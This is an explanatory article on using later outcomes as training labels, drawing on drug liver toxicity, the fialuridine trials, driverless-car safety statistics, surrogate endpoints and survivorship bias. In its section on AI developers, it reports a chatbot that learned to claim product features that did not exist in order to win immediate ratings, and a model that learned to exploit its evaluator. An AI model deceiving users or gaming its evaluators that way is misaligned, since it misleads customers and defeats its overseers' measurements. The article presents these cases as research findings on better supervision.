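# Delayed outcomes as training labels for cases nobody can judge in advance

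## What a delayed outcome label is

In machine learning, a delayed outcome label is a label for a case that comes from what later happened, not from anyone's assessment when the case arose. Such labels are useful in drug development, where a chemist knows exactly what "toxic to the human liver" means but cannot tell whether a new molecule will be toxic to anyone's liver. *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration to drug developers, defines the severe form as irreversible liver failure that kills the patient or requires a transplant. *Integration of in vitro and in silico approaches* (Geci, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in published comparisons, liver toxicity in animals agreed with liver toxicity in humans only 40% to 70% of the time. With few exceptions, the drugs that turned out to cause severe injury had shown no clear liver toxicity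 in animals, and they harmed perhaps one patient in 5,000 to 10,000, or fewer. Many of these drugs were found to cause it only after they were on sale.

The chemist understands the concept but cannot label its instances. Similarly, a banker knows what it means for a borrower to default but not which of this morning's applicants will. Judging whether a joke is offensive poses the opposite problem. People answer at once but disagree about what "offensive" covers, and waiting a year would not help them.

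In machine learning, supervision means giving a system the answers or scores it learns from. A label is the answer for one case, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a molecule. Many labels come from people who look at a case and decide what it is, as a radiologist does with a scan. When the answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet, a person can only judge the case in advance. A delayed outcome label replaces that judgment with the outcome once it is known.

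### The timeline

A case arises at time *t* with features *x*, which are everything on record about it at that time. Someone takes an action *a*, and at a later time *s*, someone records an outcome *Y*. For a molecule, *x* might be its structure and laboratory results, *a* might be the dose and how often patients take it, and *Y* might be whether liver injury followed. Training then pairs *x* with *Y*. The features must exclude anything that became known after *t*, or the model will learn to use information that reveals the outcome instead of predicting it.

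In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied this scheme to news events. Their language model was given only articles published by time *t* and estimated the probability that an event would happen by time *s*. A separate model used later sources to determine whether it had. All the outcomes were already settled when training began. The delay in a delayed outcome label is therefore the time between the case and its outcome, and the trainer doesn't have to wait for it to pass. Old records work as well as new ones if no information about the outcome leaks into the features.

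Gomes and colleagues, in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), define this gap as verification latency, the arrival time of the label minus the arrival time of the case. It is infinite if the label never arrives. The gap varies widely, even within one field. Fialuridine, an experimental antiviral drug, did its worst damage over months. In software, *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites earlier work in which defects came to light anywhere from one day to more than 11 years after the change that caused them, with medians typically around 90 days or less. Researchers in that field often wait a set period, such as 90 days, and treat a change as clean if no defect has turned up by then, though one may still appear later.

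A case still waiting for its label also carries information. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) gives the example of a website visitor who has bought nothing by day seven and is therefore less likely to buy at all. Throwing out every unresolved case discards this information.

### Potential outcomes

The timeline includes the action *a* because the outcome usually depends on it. Statisticians write *Y*(*a*) for the potential outcome under action *a*, which is what would happen to the case if someone took that action, whether or not anyone did. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Hernán and Robins, explains the notation with two heart patients, Zeus and Hera. Here *a* = 1 means a transplant, *a* = 0 means no transplant, and *Y* = 1 means death within five days. Zeus has the transplant and dies, but would have lived without it, so *Y*(1) = 1 and *Y*(0) = 0, and the transplant caused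 his death. Hera has the transplant and lives, and would have lived without it, so both of her potential outcomes are 0 and the transplant made no difference.

A real hospital would record only that Zeus had a transplant and died, and that Hera had one and lived. It would have no record of what would have happened to either of them without surgery. Nobody can observe how the same unit responds both to a treatment and to its alternative, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For each case, at most one potential outcome becomes a label, the outcome under the action taken.

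Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. If some patients receive the transplant and others do not, and the way they are selected meets the right conditions, the two groups give estimates of the average of *Y*(1) and the average of *Y*(0). Holland calls this the statistical solution and notes that it rests on assumptions that are usually untestable. An average can also hide individual effects. In the textbook's invented family of 20, ten would die with a transplant and ten without, so the average effect is zero, even though the operation would kill six people who would otherwise have lived and save another six.

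### Later opinions, instant checks and replayable games

An expert's opinion is not an outcome, even when it is given later. A second pathologist who looks at the same slide a year later sees only what the first one saw. Similarly, Turtel and colleagues point out that a language model judging another model's answer re-evaluates information the other model already had, and can pass on its own biases. An opinion from someone who has since seen the result is better evidence, but it is still an opinion.

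An experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. Simulated customers asked a chatbot about three products, chose one or none, and compared the service they had received. The researchers also computed a "true utility" for each choice: −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. When they trained the chatbot on ratings made on the spot, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products did not have. When the raters first saw a simulated result of the purchase, satisfaction and true utility rose together. The rating on the spot is a judgment in advance, the rating with hindsight is a later opinion, and the outcome is whether, for example, the television had the resolution the customer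 wanted. The raters were themselves a language model, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism clearly but is weaker evidence about human shoppers, although the researchers also found an advantage for hindsight training in a study with people.

Answers that a computer can check at once also differ from delayed outcomes. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a unit test (a small program that checks one behaviour of another program) passes or fails within seconds. Nothing has to happen in the world first, and anyone can repeat the check. The same software can have both kinds of label, since it may pass every test today and still fail for a customer months later, but only the later failure is a delayed outcome.

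The reward at the end of a simulated game comes late, sometimes after hundreds of moves. But a programmer can restore the exact position, try another move and see how that game ends, and so observe several potential outcomes of one case. Holland discusses the example of someone who flicks a light switch on and off and may feel that they have seen both potential outcomes. They are right only if the room behaves the same way each time, which a simulator can guarantee. But nobody can return a patient to the morning before an operation, or give a nine-year-old the same school year twice under two arithmetic programmes.

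### Why AI developers want them

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The method assumes that the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Jan Leike, who had worked on this problem at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours that this assumption would fail as AI systems took on harder tasks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a later talk by Leike (2024), describes the resulting problem as a yes-or-no question that has a true answer the trainer usually can't get. One example is whether a human was harmed during a long series of actions by an AI agent.

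Leike thought in 2024 that paid raters could usually still judge a chatbot's answers, but he saw some evidence that human feedback will not scale. It came from an experiment in which a small model took the human's place and supplied labels for training a larger one. The larger model did noticeably better than the small one on a range of language tasks, but it was hardly better at predicting which of two responses people prefer, the task closest to what human raters do. Leike cautioned that people differ from small models.

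Replacing the human rater with a model does not remove the difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training on a language model's verdicts, without correct answers. Where both methods were possible, the paper reports results comparable to training on true labels, until prolonged training led the model to exploit its evaluator. Stopping early or mixing in a few true labels reduced the problem, but training on true labels worked best where they were available.

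Outcomes seem to offer true labels without a rater, though whether they can replace judgment is a further question. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that researchers who want to measure progress need tasks that come from the real world, that people cannot judge unaided, and that still have some ground truth. A question about the future that has since resolved can meet all three conditions. Leike also points out that many questions have no good outcome test, and that nobody should let an agent's plan run just to find out whether it hurts someone.

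### Scoring predictions against outcomes

Researchers often use three measures to compare predictions with outcomes. A forecaster has good calibration if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

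Suppose a model gives four molecules a 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 probability of being toxic, and the ones at 0.9 and 0.4 prove toxic. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.01, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.185. The model ranks three of the four pairs of a toxic and a harmless molecule correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving every probability would leave the AUC the same but worsen the Brier score to about 0.26.

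Before Turtel and colleagues trained it further, the open language model Qwen3-32B had a Brier score of 0.247 on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. For liver injury, Geci and colleagues combined laboratory toxicity measurements with computer predictions of how much of a drug would reach the blood, all obtainable before human trials. Their AUC was 0.91 for separating drugs of no concern from a group containing the most harmful drugs and those that had failed in clinical development. It was 0.86 when they added drugs of lesser concern to the harmful group. *ToxLens* (2026), a model that predicts toxicity from molecular structure, reached an AUC of 0.89 on a standard liver-injury benchmark. These models rank drugs well, but the chemist cannot tell from a good ranking whether one new molecule is toxic. AUC does not measure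 how many molecules in a batch are toxic, and only about a fifth of the drugs that Geci and colleagues collected were of no concern.

### Four questions to ask of a recorded outcome

All of these scores treat the recorded outcome as correct and complete. Before relying on it, users of the data should check whether it was observed for every case, which action had been taken, whether the prediction influenced it, and whether people identified it correctly.

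A late label and a missing label can look the same in a dataset, since both leave an empty field. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) contrasts card fraud, which a bank may confirm only weeks after the payment, with lending and medical screening, where labels appear only for the people whom an earlier decision accepted. The bank can wait for the fraud label, but a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If a model made the rejections, its own decisions have removed some of the evidence of its mistakes.

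Mifepristone shows why the action matters. Doctors mostly use the drug to end pregnancies, in a single dose of 200 milligrams. DILIrank, a database that grades medicines by their risk to the liver, lists it as no concern. Geci and colleagues' method flagged it as risky, which at first looked like an error. They then found that since 2012 US doctors have also been able to prescribe it daily for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder, and that three case reports from 2019 to 2023 attributed liver injury in such patients to the drug. They concluded that the database entry is wrong. In the notation above, the entry may be a fair record of *Y*(single dose), but people had been reading it as a fact about the molecule.

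Some outcomes don't depend on the forecast. A private prediction about an election doesn't change the vote, and Turtel and colleagues chose their events on the understanding that the model could not affect them. But when a lender charges more to borrowers with poor credit scores, their repayments become harder to meet, so the scores may partly cause some of the defaults that seem to confirm them.

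Even when an outcome happens in plain view, someone has to identify it. According to the FDA, drug injuries can resemble almost every known liver disease, and no finding, even under a microscope, makes the diagnosis certain. Doctors have to rule out viral hepatitis, alcohol, other medicines and poor blood flow. If they diagnose viral hepatitis when the drug caused the injury, the patient enters the data as someone who took the drug without harm, and a model trained on that record learns to rate the drug as safer than it is.

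## Late harms, rare failures and measurements that stand in for the outcome

Doctors are most likely to blame something else for a drug injury when the injury appears late and resembles the illness they are treating. Fialuridine (FIAU), an experimental drug for chronic hepatitis B, a viral liver infection, caused injuries of this kind. In 1993 it killed five of the 15 patients in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the government then commissioned an independent inquiry. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) describes the drug's earlier trials, after which several patients had died. The investigators had attributed none of those deaths to the drug.

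### The fialuridine trials

Before 1993, no course of fialuridine lasted longer than four weeks. In the first trial, which ran from October 1990 to June 1992, 43 people with HIV took the drug for about two weeks, and researchers followed them for another four. Thirty of them also had hepatitis B, and in most of these patients hepatitis B DNA in the blood fell too low to measure. According to the Institute of Medicine, the investigators agreed that they had never seen such a striking effect on the virus.

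In some patients the liver enzymes ALT and AST also rose. Liver cells contain these enzymes, and a large amount of them in the blood usually means liver damage. In hepatitis B, a rise can also mean the patient is improving, because the enzymes often rise for a time when the immune system clears the virus, alone or with the help of the drug interferon. Doctors call this a flare. The investigators knew this pattern well and took the rises as a sign that fialuridine was working.

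Four patients whose virus had returned took a second course of about two weeks. Three of them died within six months of their last dose, one of pancreatitis and two of liver failure. The investigators attributed the pancreatitis to ddI, an HIV medicine known to cause it, and one of the liver failures to infection with several hepatitis viruses. The other patient with liver failure died in May 1992, but the investigators did not hear of the death until July 1993.

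The next trial began in April 1992 with 24 patients who had hepatitis B but not HIV. They took the drug for 28 days because the researchers had too little animal data to justify a longer course. Follow-up lasted six months. Side effects during treatment were mild. The virus became undetectable in nine patients, eight of whom had flares.

One of the 24 was a 59-year-old man whom the Institute of Medicine calls patient 4D. He finished treatment in early September 1992 and felt well at his next visit. In October he had fatigue, nausea and numb feet, and his ALT was two to four times its earlier level, which his doctors took for another flare. In November he had his gallbladder removed against the advice of the NIH doctors, and the surgeons found no gallstones. Fluid then collected in his abdomen, lactic acid built up in his blood, and he died in January 1993, four months after his last dose.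 A liver sample from the operation had looked much like his samples from before treatment, but the autopsy showed a marked build-up of fat in the liver cells. Since the change had come after the operation, the investigators concluded that he had died of surgical complications, perhaps from the anaesthetic. No one recognised his death as the first clear fialuridine death until after the next trial.

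The virus had come back in most patients after the four-week course, so the 1993 trial was planned to last 24 weeks. Ten patients, all from the previous trial, started between late March and late April, and five more started in June. For eight weeks the first ten had only mild side effects, and their viral DNA fell sharply. After week nine the side effects grew worse, and the researchers reduced the dose for four patients and stopped it for three. On June 22 they reviewed the trial with its sponsor, Eli Lilly, and decided to continue for another week. According to the Institute of Medicine, they did so because viral DNA had fallen in all ten patients and had become undetectable in six.

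Three days later, a patient who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went to hospital with a failing liver. The investigators recognised the pattern from patient 4D and halted the trial the next day, but this was too late for people who had already taken the drug for two months. Seven of the ten long-term patients developed severe toxicity. Five of them died, and two survived after liver transplants. The other three had milder liver damage, and the five patients who had taken the drug for less than a month had no symptoms. The investigators concluded in their report, *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine* (Mckenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995), that the drug had probably damaged mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, throughout the body.

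Studies of fialuridine in mice, rats, dogs and primates had given no clear warning, and a drug that had clearly failed those studies would not have reached patients. Two decades later, Xu, Nishimura and colleagues reproduced the injury in mice with humanised livers (*Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, 2014).

### What hid the harm

The observation window was too short. Severe toxicity appeared after nine weeks of continuous treatment, and nobody had previously taken the drug for more than four. Longer follow-up after a short course would have been of limited help. The 24-patient trial followed people for six months, and the investigators knew about patient 4D's death but misread it. The cut-off date can also decide the label. The Institute of Medicine reanalysed the trials as if researchers had followed everyone for exactly 26 weeks after enrolment. Patient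 4D died in week 27, so that analysis counts him as a survivor. A longer window would have included his death, but also more deaths unconnected with the drug.

None of the trials had a designed comparison group. When a seriously ill patient dies after taking a drug, the record doesn't show whether the patient would have died without it. A comparison group at least shows how often similar patients die without the drug. The Institute of Medicine had to guess that rate, and assumed that between 2% and 4% of untreated hepatitis B patients would die in a year. At those rates, a group of 24 would have between a 21% and a 38% chance of at least one death in six months, so Patient 4D's death was not statistically unusual. Five deaths among 15 patients would have a chance below 2 in 100,000 even at the higher rate, but those deaths came after the investigators had stopped the trial.

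The harm also resembled the disease. Fialuridine damaged the livers of people who already had liver disease, so doctors had a ready and often correct explanation for abnormal enzymes, which could be high even in patients who were recovering. The liver enzyme ALT was a poor guide to this toxicity. In the seven severely affected patients it rose on average to less than twice its starting level, while bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver removes from the blood, went from normal to more than ten times as high. One man's ALT fell from about 140 before treatment to 59 when he stopped taking the drug, and he died less than three weeks later.

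Fixing one of these faults would not have fixed the others. The first trial happened to include 13 people without hepatitis B, who took the highest doses. None of them had a large rise in ALT or AST, which supported the view that the rises in the other patients were flares, and the Institute of Medicine still thought so in hindsight. This comparison led to the correct explanation of the enzyme rises, but the 13 people took the drug for only two weeks, so it could not have revealed a harm that needed nine weeks of treatment.

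With the same recruitment, randomly assigning half the patients in the 1993 trial to a placebo would also have meant that half as many received the drug and that they started it more slowly. Instead, ten people began treatment within a month, so most had reached a dangerous level of exposure before the first one collapsed.

#### The dispute over the earlier deaths

Official reviewers disagreed about how many warnings there had been. An FDA task force reviewed the earlier trials of fialuridine and its parent compound and identified ten clinical events that might have been liver or pancreas injuries. The investigators and sponsors had considered each event separately and attributed none of them to the drug. Each time, they could point to an existing disease, another medicine or a more recent event. The task force proposed a worst-case analysis, in which researchers would assume that the drug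 had caused every bad event and then try to refute that assumption.

The Institute of Medicine agreed that sponsors should collect all the events together, but rejected the worst-case assumption. It argued that most approved medicines for serious diseases would do very badly under such a rule. It agreed with the task force about patient 4D but disagreed about several others. One man had abdominal pain four months after treatment, and a surgeon removed a stone from his bile duct. The task force recorded a significant event related to the drug, though it admitted the stone made interpretation difficult. The Institute of Medicine thought the stone was the more plausible cause.

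Public Citizen (1993), a consumer advocacy group, went further than either by arguing that the deaths were preventable. It pointed to rises in liver enzymes among monkeys and to a study in which Eli Lilly gave the drug to 16 healthy volunteers. One volunteer's ALT rose sevenfold after two 5-milligram doses, and the volunteers had no hepatitis that could have explained this as a flare. The group accused Lilly of failing to report the rise promptly and said the company should have stopped the NIH trial. The Institute of Medicine replied that the volunteers had no symptoms and had taken very little of the drug, while sick patients had apparently tolerated ten to a hundred times as much. It also argued that enzyme rises did not track the fatal toxicity, so stopping a trial because of them would have meant acting on a mistaken inference.

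That reply is convincing about what the enzyme rises meant, but less convincing about whether the trial should have continued. Stopping it for a mistaken reason would still have saved lives. However, the task force found large enzyme rises in 24 of 79 patients in the earlier trials, and if most of these were flares, a rule of stopping whenever they appeared would also end trials of antiviral drugs that worked. Anyone who turns such records into training data faces the same trade-off. A model trained on the original investigators' labels would learn that four weeks of fialuridine was harmless, while one trained on worst-case labels would learn that drugs are to blame whenever sick people get sicker.

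### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Before patient 4D fell ill, the 24-patient trial appeared to have produced no severe harm. Even a count of zero gives some information about the risk. If *p* is the chance that any one patient suffers the harm, and patients are independent, the chance that all *n* patients escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, so if the risk were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such trials would see no severe harm.

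The bound is the value of *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for groups of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or no complications.

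For 24 patients the rule gives 12.5%. The group is a little small for the approximation, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which yields 11.7%. So even if the trial had seen no severe harms, that result would have been compatible with a true rate of about one patient in nine. Rarer harms require larger groups. If a drug causes severe liver injury in one patient in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Trials at this early stage typically have 20 to 40 patients, and the Institute of Medicine warned that they will miss most harms, with or without a comparison group.

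The count of zero drug deaths was also wrong, because patient 4D's death was misattributed. Including it gives one event in 24 patients and raises the exact upper bound from about 12% to about 18%.

Even with correct labels, the bound would apply only to taking fialuridine for 28 days, with check-ups over six months. Extending it to 13 weeks of treatment requires an assumption about how risk changes with time. The simplest is that every week carries the same risk. Twenty-four patients treated for four weeks make 96 patient-weeks, and zero events in 96 patient-weeks give an upper bound of about 3% a week, or about 33% over 13 weeks. In the 1993 trial, the figure among the long-term patients was 70%. The assumption of constant risk was wrong because the damage built up, and no number of additional patients on four-week courses would have revealed the error.

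For this reason *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who meet a claim of no serious harm to ask how carefully the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators expect companies to use the rule to estimate the frequency of a harm that appeared only after a drug went on sale. An upper bound from a small trial can then mislead in the other direction, making a very rare harm look more common than it is.

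### Counting miles

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In the United States in the mid-2010s, about 1.09 people died on the roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were at least as safe. With no fatal failures, they would need about 275 million miles, which is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

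This is the easiest case. After one death, the cars would need a total of about 435 million miles to support the same claim. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before the public began to use them. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, researchers also cannot wait for several failures before estimating the risk.

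Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has now published an analysis of more than 270 million miles travelled without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but Waymo's main result concerns a different outcome, crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault. The analysis found 841 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 predicted by the human benchmark, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

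Severe crashes are rarer, so there are fewer to count. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes against a benchmark of 58. That is still strong evidence, but the category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show that there were no fatal crashes, as the 275-million-mile calculation requires. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's record included one or two deaths, that would be too few to tell whether its cars were much safer than human drivers or about as safe.

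| | What it can support | What it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| 275 million miles with no deaths (Kalra and Paddock) | With 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than the human average | That the cars are safer than people, or by how much |
| More than 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes (Waymo) | Far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in the same cities | A precise death rate, or safety on other kinds of road |

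With this many injury crashes, the main uncertainty is in the comparison with human drivers. An earlier edition of Waymo's analysis used a human benchmark for surface streets, which excludes freeways. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The definition of a crash also matters, because companies report many minor bumps that a human driver would never report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, therefore estimated which crashes a driver would have had to report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, only about 22% of 736 public-road crashes involving automated cars from several companies met that standard. Without this step, the driverless cars would have looked much worse than people because their crash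 record was more complete.

The RAND calculation uses only the miles driven, but nobody starts from complete ignorance about a new car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher whose group reworked the problem argues that developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already had. The answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

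A simple invented case shows how much prior confidence matters. Suppose a new car either matches the human death rate or has a tenth of it. The chance of driving 275 million miles without a death is about 5% at the human rate and about 74% at a tenth of it. After those miles, someone who was initially 50% confident in the safer possibility should be 94% confident, but someone who began at 10% should reach only 62%. After a software update or a move to a new city, it is also unclear how much of the old record still applies, much as fialuridine's four-week record did not carry over to nine weeks.

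### Surrogates

When the outcome that matters is slow or rare, researchers usually measure a surrogate, which is an earlier measurement used in its place. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour shrinkage for survival. In the fialuridine trials the surrogate was viral DNA. Patients with chronic hepatitis B want to avoid liver failure and liver cancer, which can take decades to develop, while viral DNA changes within days. Fialuridine did reduce viral DNA, and a model trained to choose drugs by that effect would have ranked it above everything else doctors had tried.

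#### Prentice's criterion

Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, set out in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) what a surrogate has to do. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The central condition for this concerns three quantities: the treatment *Z*, the surrogate *S* and the outcome *Y*. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

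P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the prediction. The surrogate therefore has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger requirement than correlation. An invented example about irregular heartbeats shows the difference.

| | Patients whose irregular beats stop | Deaths if the beats stop | Deaths if they continue | Deaths overall |
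|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 20% | 2% | 4% | 3.6% |
| With the drug | 90% | 7% | 9% | 7.2% |

In both rows, patients whose irregular beats stop are less likely to die. The drug stops the beats in far more patients, but it also doubles the number of deaths because it separately adds five percentage points to everyone's risk. Prentice's condition fails here because, among patients whose beats have stopped, 2% die without the drug and 7% die with it. A researcher who had data only on untreated patients would find that irregular beats are a good predictor of death, but could not discover the risk the drug adds.

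#### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to heart attack patients because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, and patients who had these frequently were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, the surrogate for survival, and only then randomly assigned the patient to continue with it or take a placebo.

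Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%). Most of the difference came from deaths the drugs were supposed to prevent, since disturbances of heart rhythm killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed minor irregularities but apparently made lethal ones more likely.

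Unlike the fialuridine trials, this trial had a comparison group, ran for long enough, and used death as its outcome, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Without the placebo group, doctors could easily have attributed the 63 deaths to the patients' existing heart damage.

A surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse when the treatment affects the outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Fialuridine, for example, harmed patients by damaging their mitochondria. Sometimes the surrogate is also only a sign of the underlying problem. Extra heartbeats may indicate a badly scarred heart, and removing them leaves the scar in place.

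#### The surrogate index

One response is to predict the late outcome from many early measurements instead of one, as Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) do in *The Surrogate Index*. Their method needs two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment with treated and untreated people, for whom only the early measurements are available so far. The second is an older set of records that contains both the early measurements and the late outcome, but need not contain the treatment.

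The researcher first uses the older records to estimate the expected outcome for each combination of early measurements *S* and background characteristics *X*, written E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]. This estimate is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment, using their own early measurements. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the untreated group's.

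The main assumption is that Prentice's condition holds for the whole set of early measurements, meaning that the treatment has no further connection with the late outcome once those measurements and background characteristics are taken into account. This is easier to believe with more measurements, because they leave fewer unmeasured routes from the treatment to the late outcome, but the data from the experiment cannot confirm it until the late outcomes arrive. The method also assumes that the relationship between early measurements and late outcomes is the same in both sets of data.

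Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of employment records. The index used employment from only the first six quarters after people entered the programme, yet its estimate came close to the actual effect on employment over the nine years. The estimate was also more precise, with standard errors 35% smaller. This is a favourable case because early employment is the same kind of outcome as later employment, and a training programme has few obvious ways to damage someone's career in year seven without affecting the first eighteen months.

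The index would probably not have predicted the harm in the fialuridine trials. Older records of hepatitis B would have contained many patients whose viral DNA fell and who then recovered, but few or none whose mitochondria were slowly failing. A model fitted to those records would have had no basis for weighting lactic acid or numbness in the feet, even if someone had measured both.

#### When surrogates have held up

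Surrogates have worked better when the treatment acts mainly through them and when researchers have checked them against the final outcome in many trials of similar treatments. Sargent and colleagues (2005) used data from 20,898 colon cancer patients in 18 randomised trials of chemotherapy after surgery to test whether survival without a recurrence at three years could replace overall survival at five. Across the groups in these trials, the correlation between the two was 0.89. More importantly for a surrogate, a treatment's effect on recurrence-free survival predicted its effect on overall survival, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlations were high partly because about 80% of the recurrences came within three years, and most patients whose cancer returned in that time died of it before year five. The result supports using the surrogate for similar chemotherapy, but a new kind of drug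 with a slow toxic effect on the heart would need its own test.

Inferring a driverless car's death rate from its injury crashes also uses a surrogate. If the car's crashes had the same mix of severity as those of human drivers, a fall of 82% in injury crashes would imply a similar fall in deaths. In Waymo's figures the mix is different, with serious crashes down by 95%. The difference so far favours the driverless cars, but it means that the ratio of deaths to injuries in human driving can't be applied to them. A rare failure that usually kills would also hardly affect the injury count.

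## Outcomes seen only for the cases that got through

Counting more cases does not help if the failures are never counted. The mathematician Abraham Wald faced this problem during the Second World War at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. He wanted to estimate how vulnerable planes were to enemy fire, but the records described damage only to planes that had returned. His work has become the standard illustration of survivorship bias, the error of learning only from the cases that remain to be observed.

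Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the popular story about Wald's advice on armour. In that story, officers plan to put armour where returning planes have the most holes, and Wald tells them to protect the engines instead, because planes hit there did not come back. Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour. However, W. Allen Wallis, who belonged to the same group as Wald, later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had worked out how to estimate how vulnerable each part was.

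### How Wald estimated the missing damage

The memoranda appeared decades later as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). In one of their invented examples, 400 planes fly a mission and 359 return. Of the returning planes, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and ten have four. Nobody knows how many hits the 41 lost planes took, or where.

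Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all the lost planes and that a plane had the same chance *q* of surviving each hit, however many it had already taken. A share *q*^*j* of the planes hit *j* times would then come back. If *a*ⱼ is the share of the 400 planes that returned with *j* hits, the share that took *j* hits, including lost planes, must be *a*ⱼ/*q*^*j*. Every plane without a hit returned, so these shares have to add up to 1 − *a*₀:

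*a*₁/*q* + *a*₂/*q*² + *a*₃/*q*³ + *a*₄/*q*⁴ = 1 − *a*₀.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.4 and the solution is *q* = 0.85, so on average a hit brought down a plane 15% of the time.

Wald then compared parts of the plane. In his example, the engines made up 26.9% of the surface but had only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. If enemy fire had struck the whole surface evenly, some of the missing engine hits must have been on planes that crashed. Wald calculated the chance of surviving an engine hit as (0.193/0.269) × 0.85, or 0.61. The fuselage had more than its share of the hits, and the same formula gives a 95% chance of surviving a hit there.

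This calculation depends on knowing how hits were spread over all the planes, and Wald showed that this can't be learned from the returning planes alone. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in one of them. The records would look the same whether the enemy never hit the other area or no plane survived a hit there. Wald thought analysts could learn the true spread from the known scatter of the guns, or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. If the engines had received only 19.3% of all hits, for example because of the angle of attack, the same records would mean that engine hits were no more dangerous than average.

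Analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

### Selective labels

The planes missing from Wald's data had failed, but in other records someone's decision removes a case before it can fail or succeed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court or commit another crime in the meantime. The court's data therefore have selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for the cases that an earlier decision let through.

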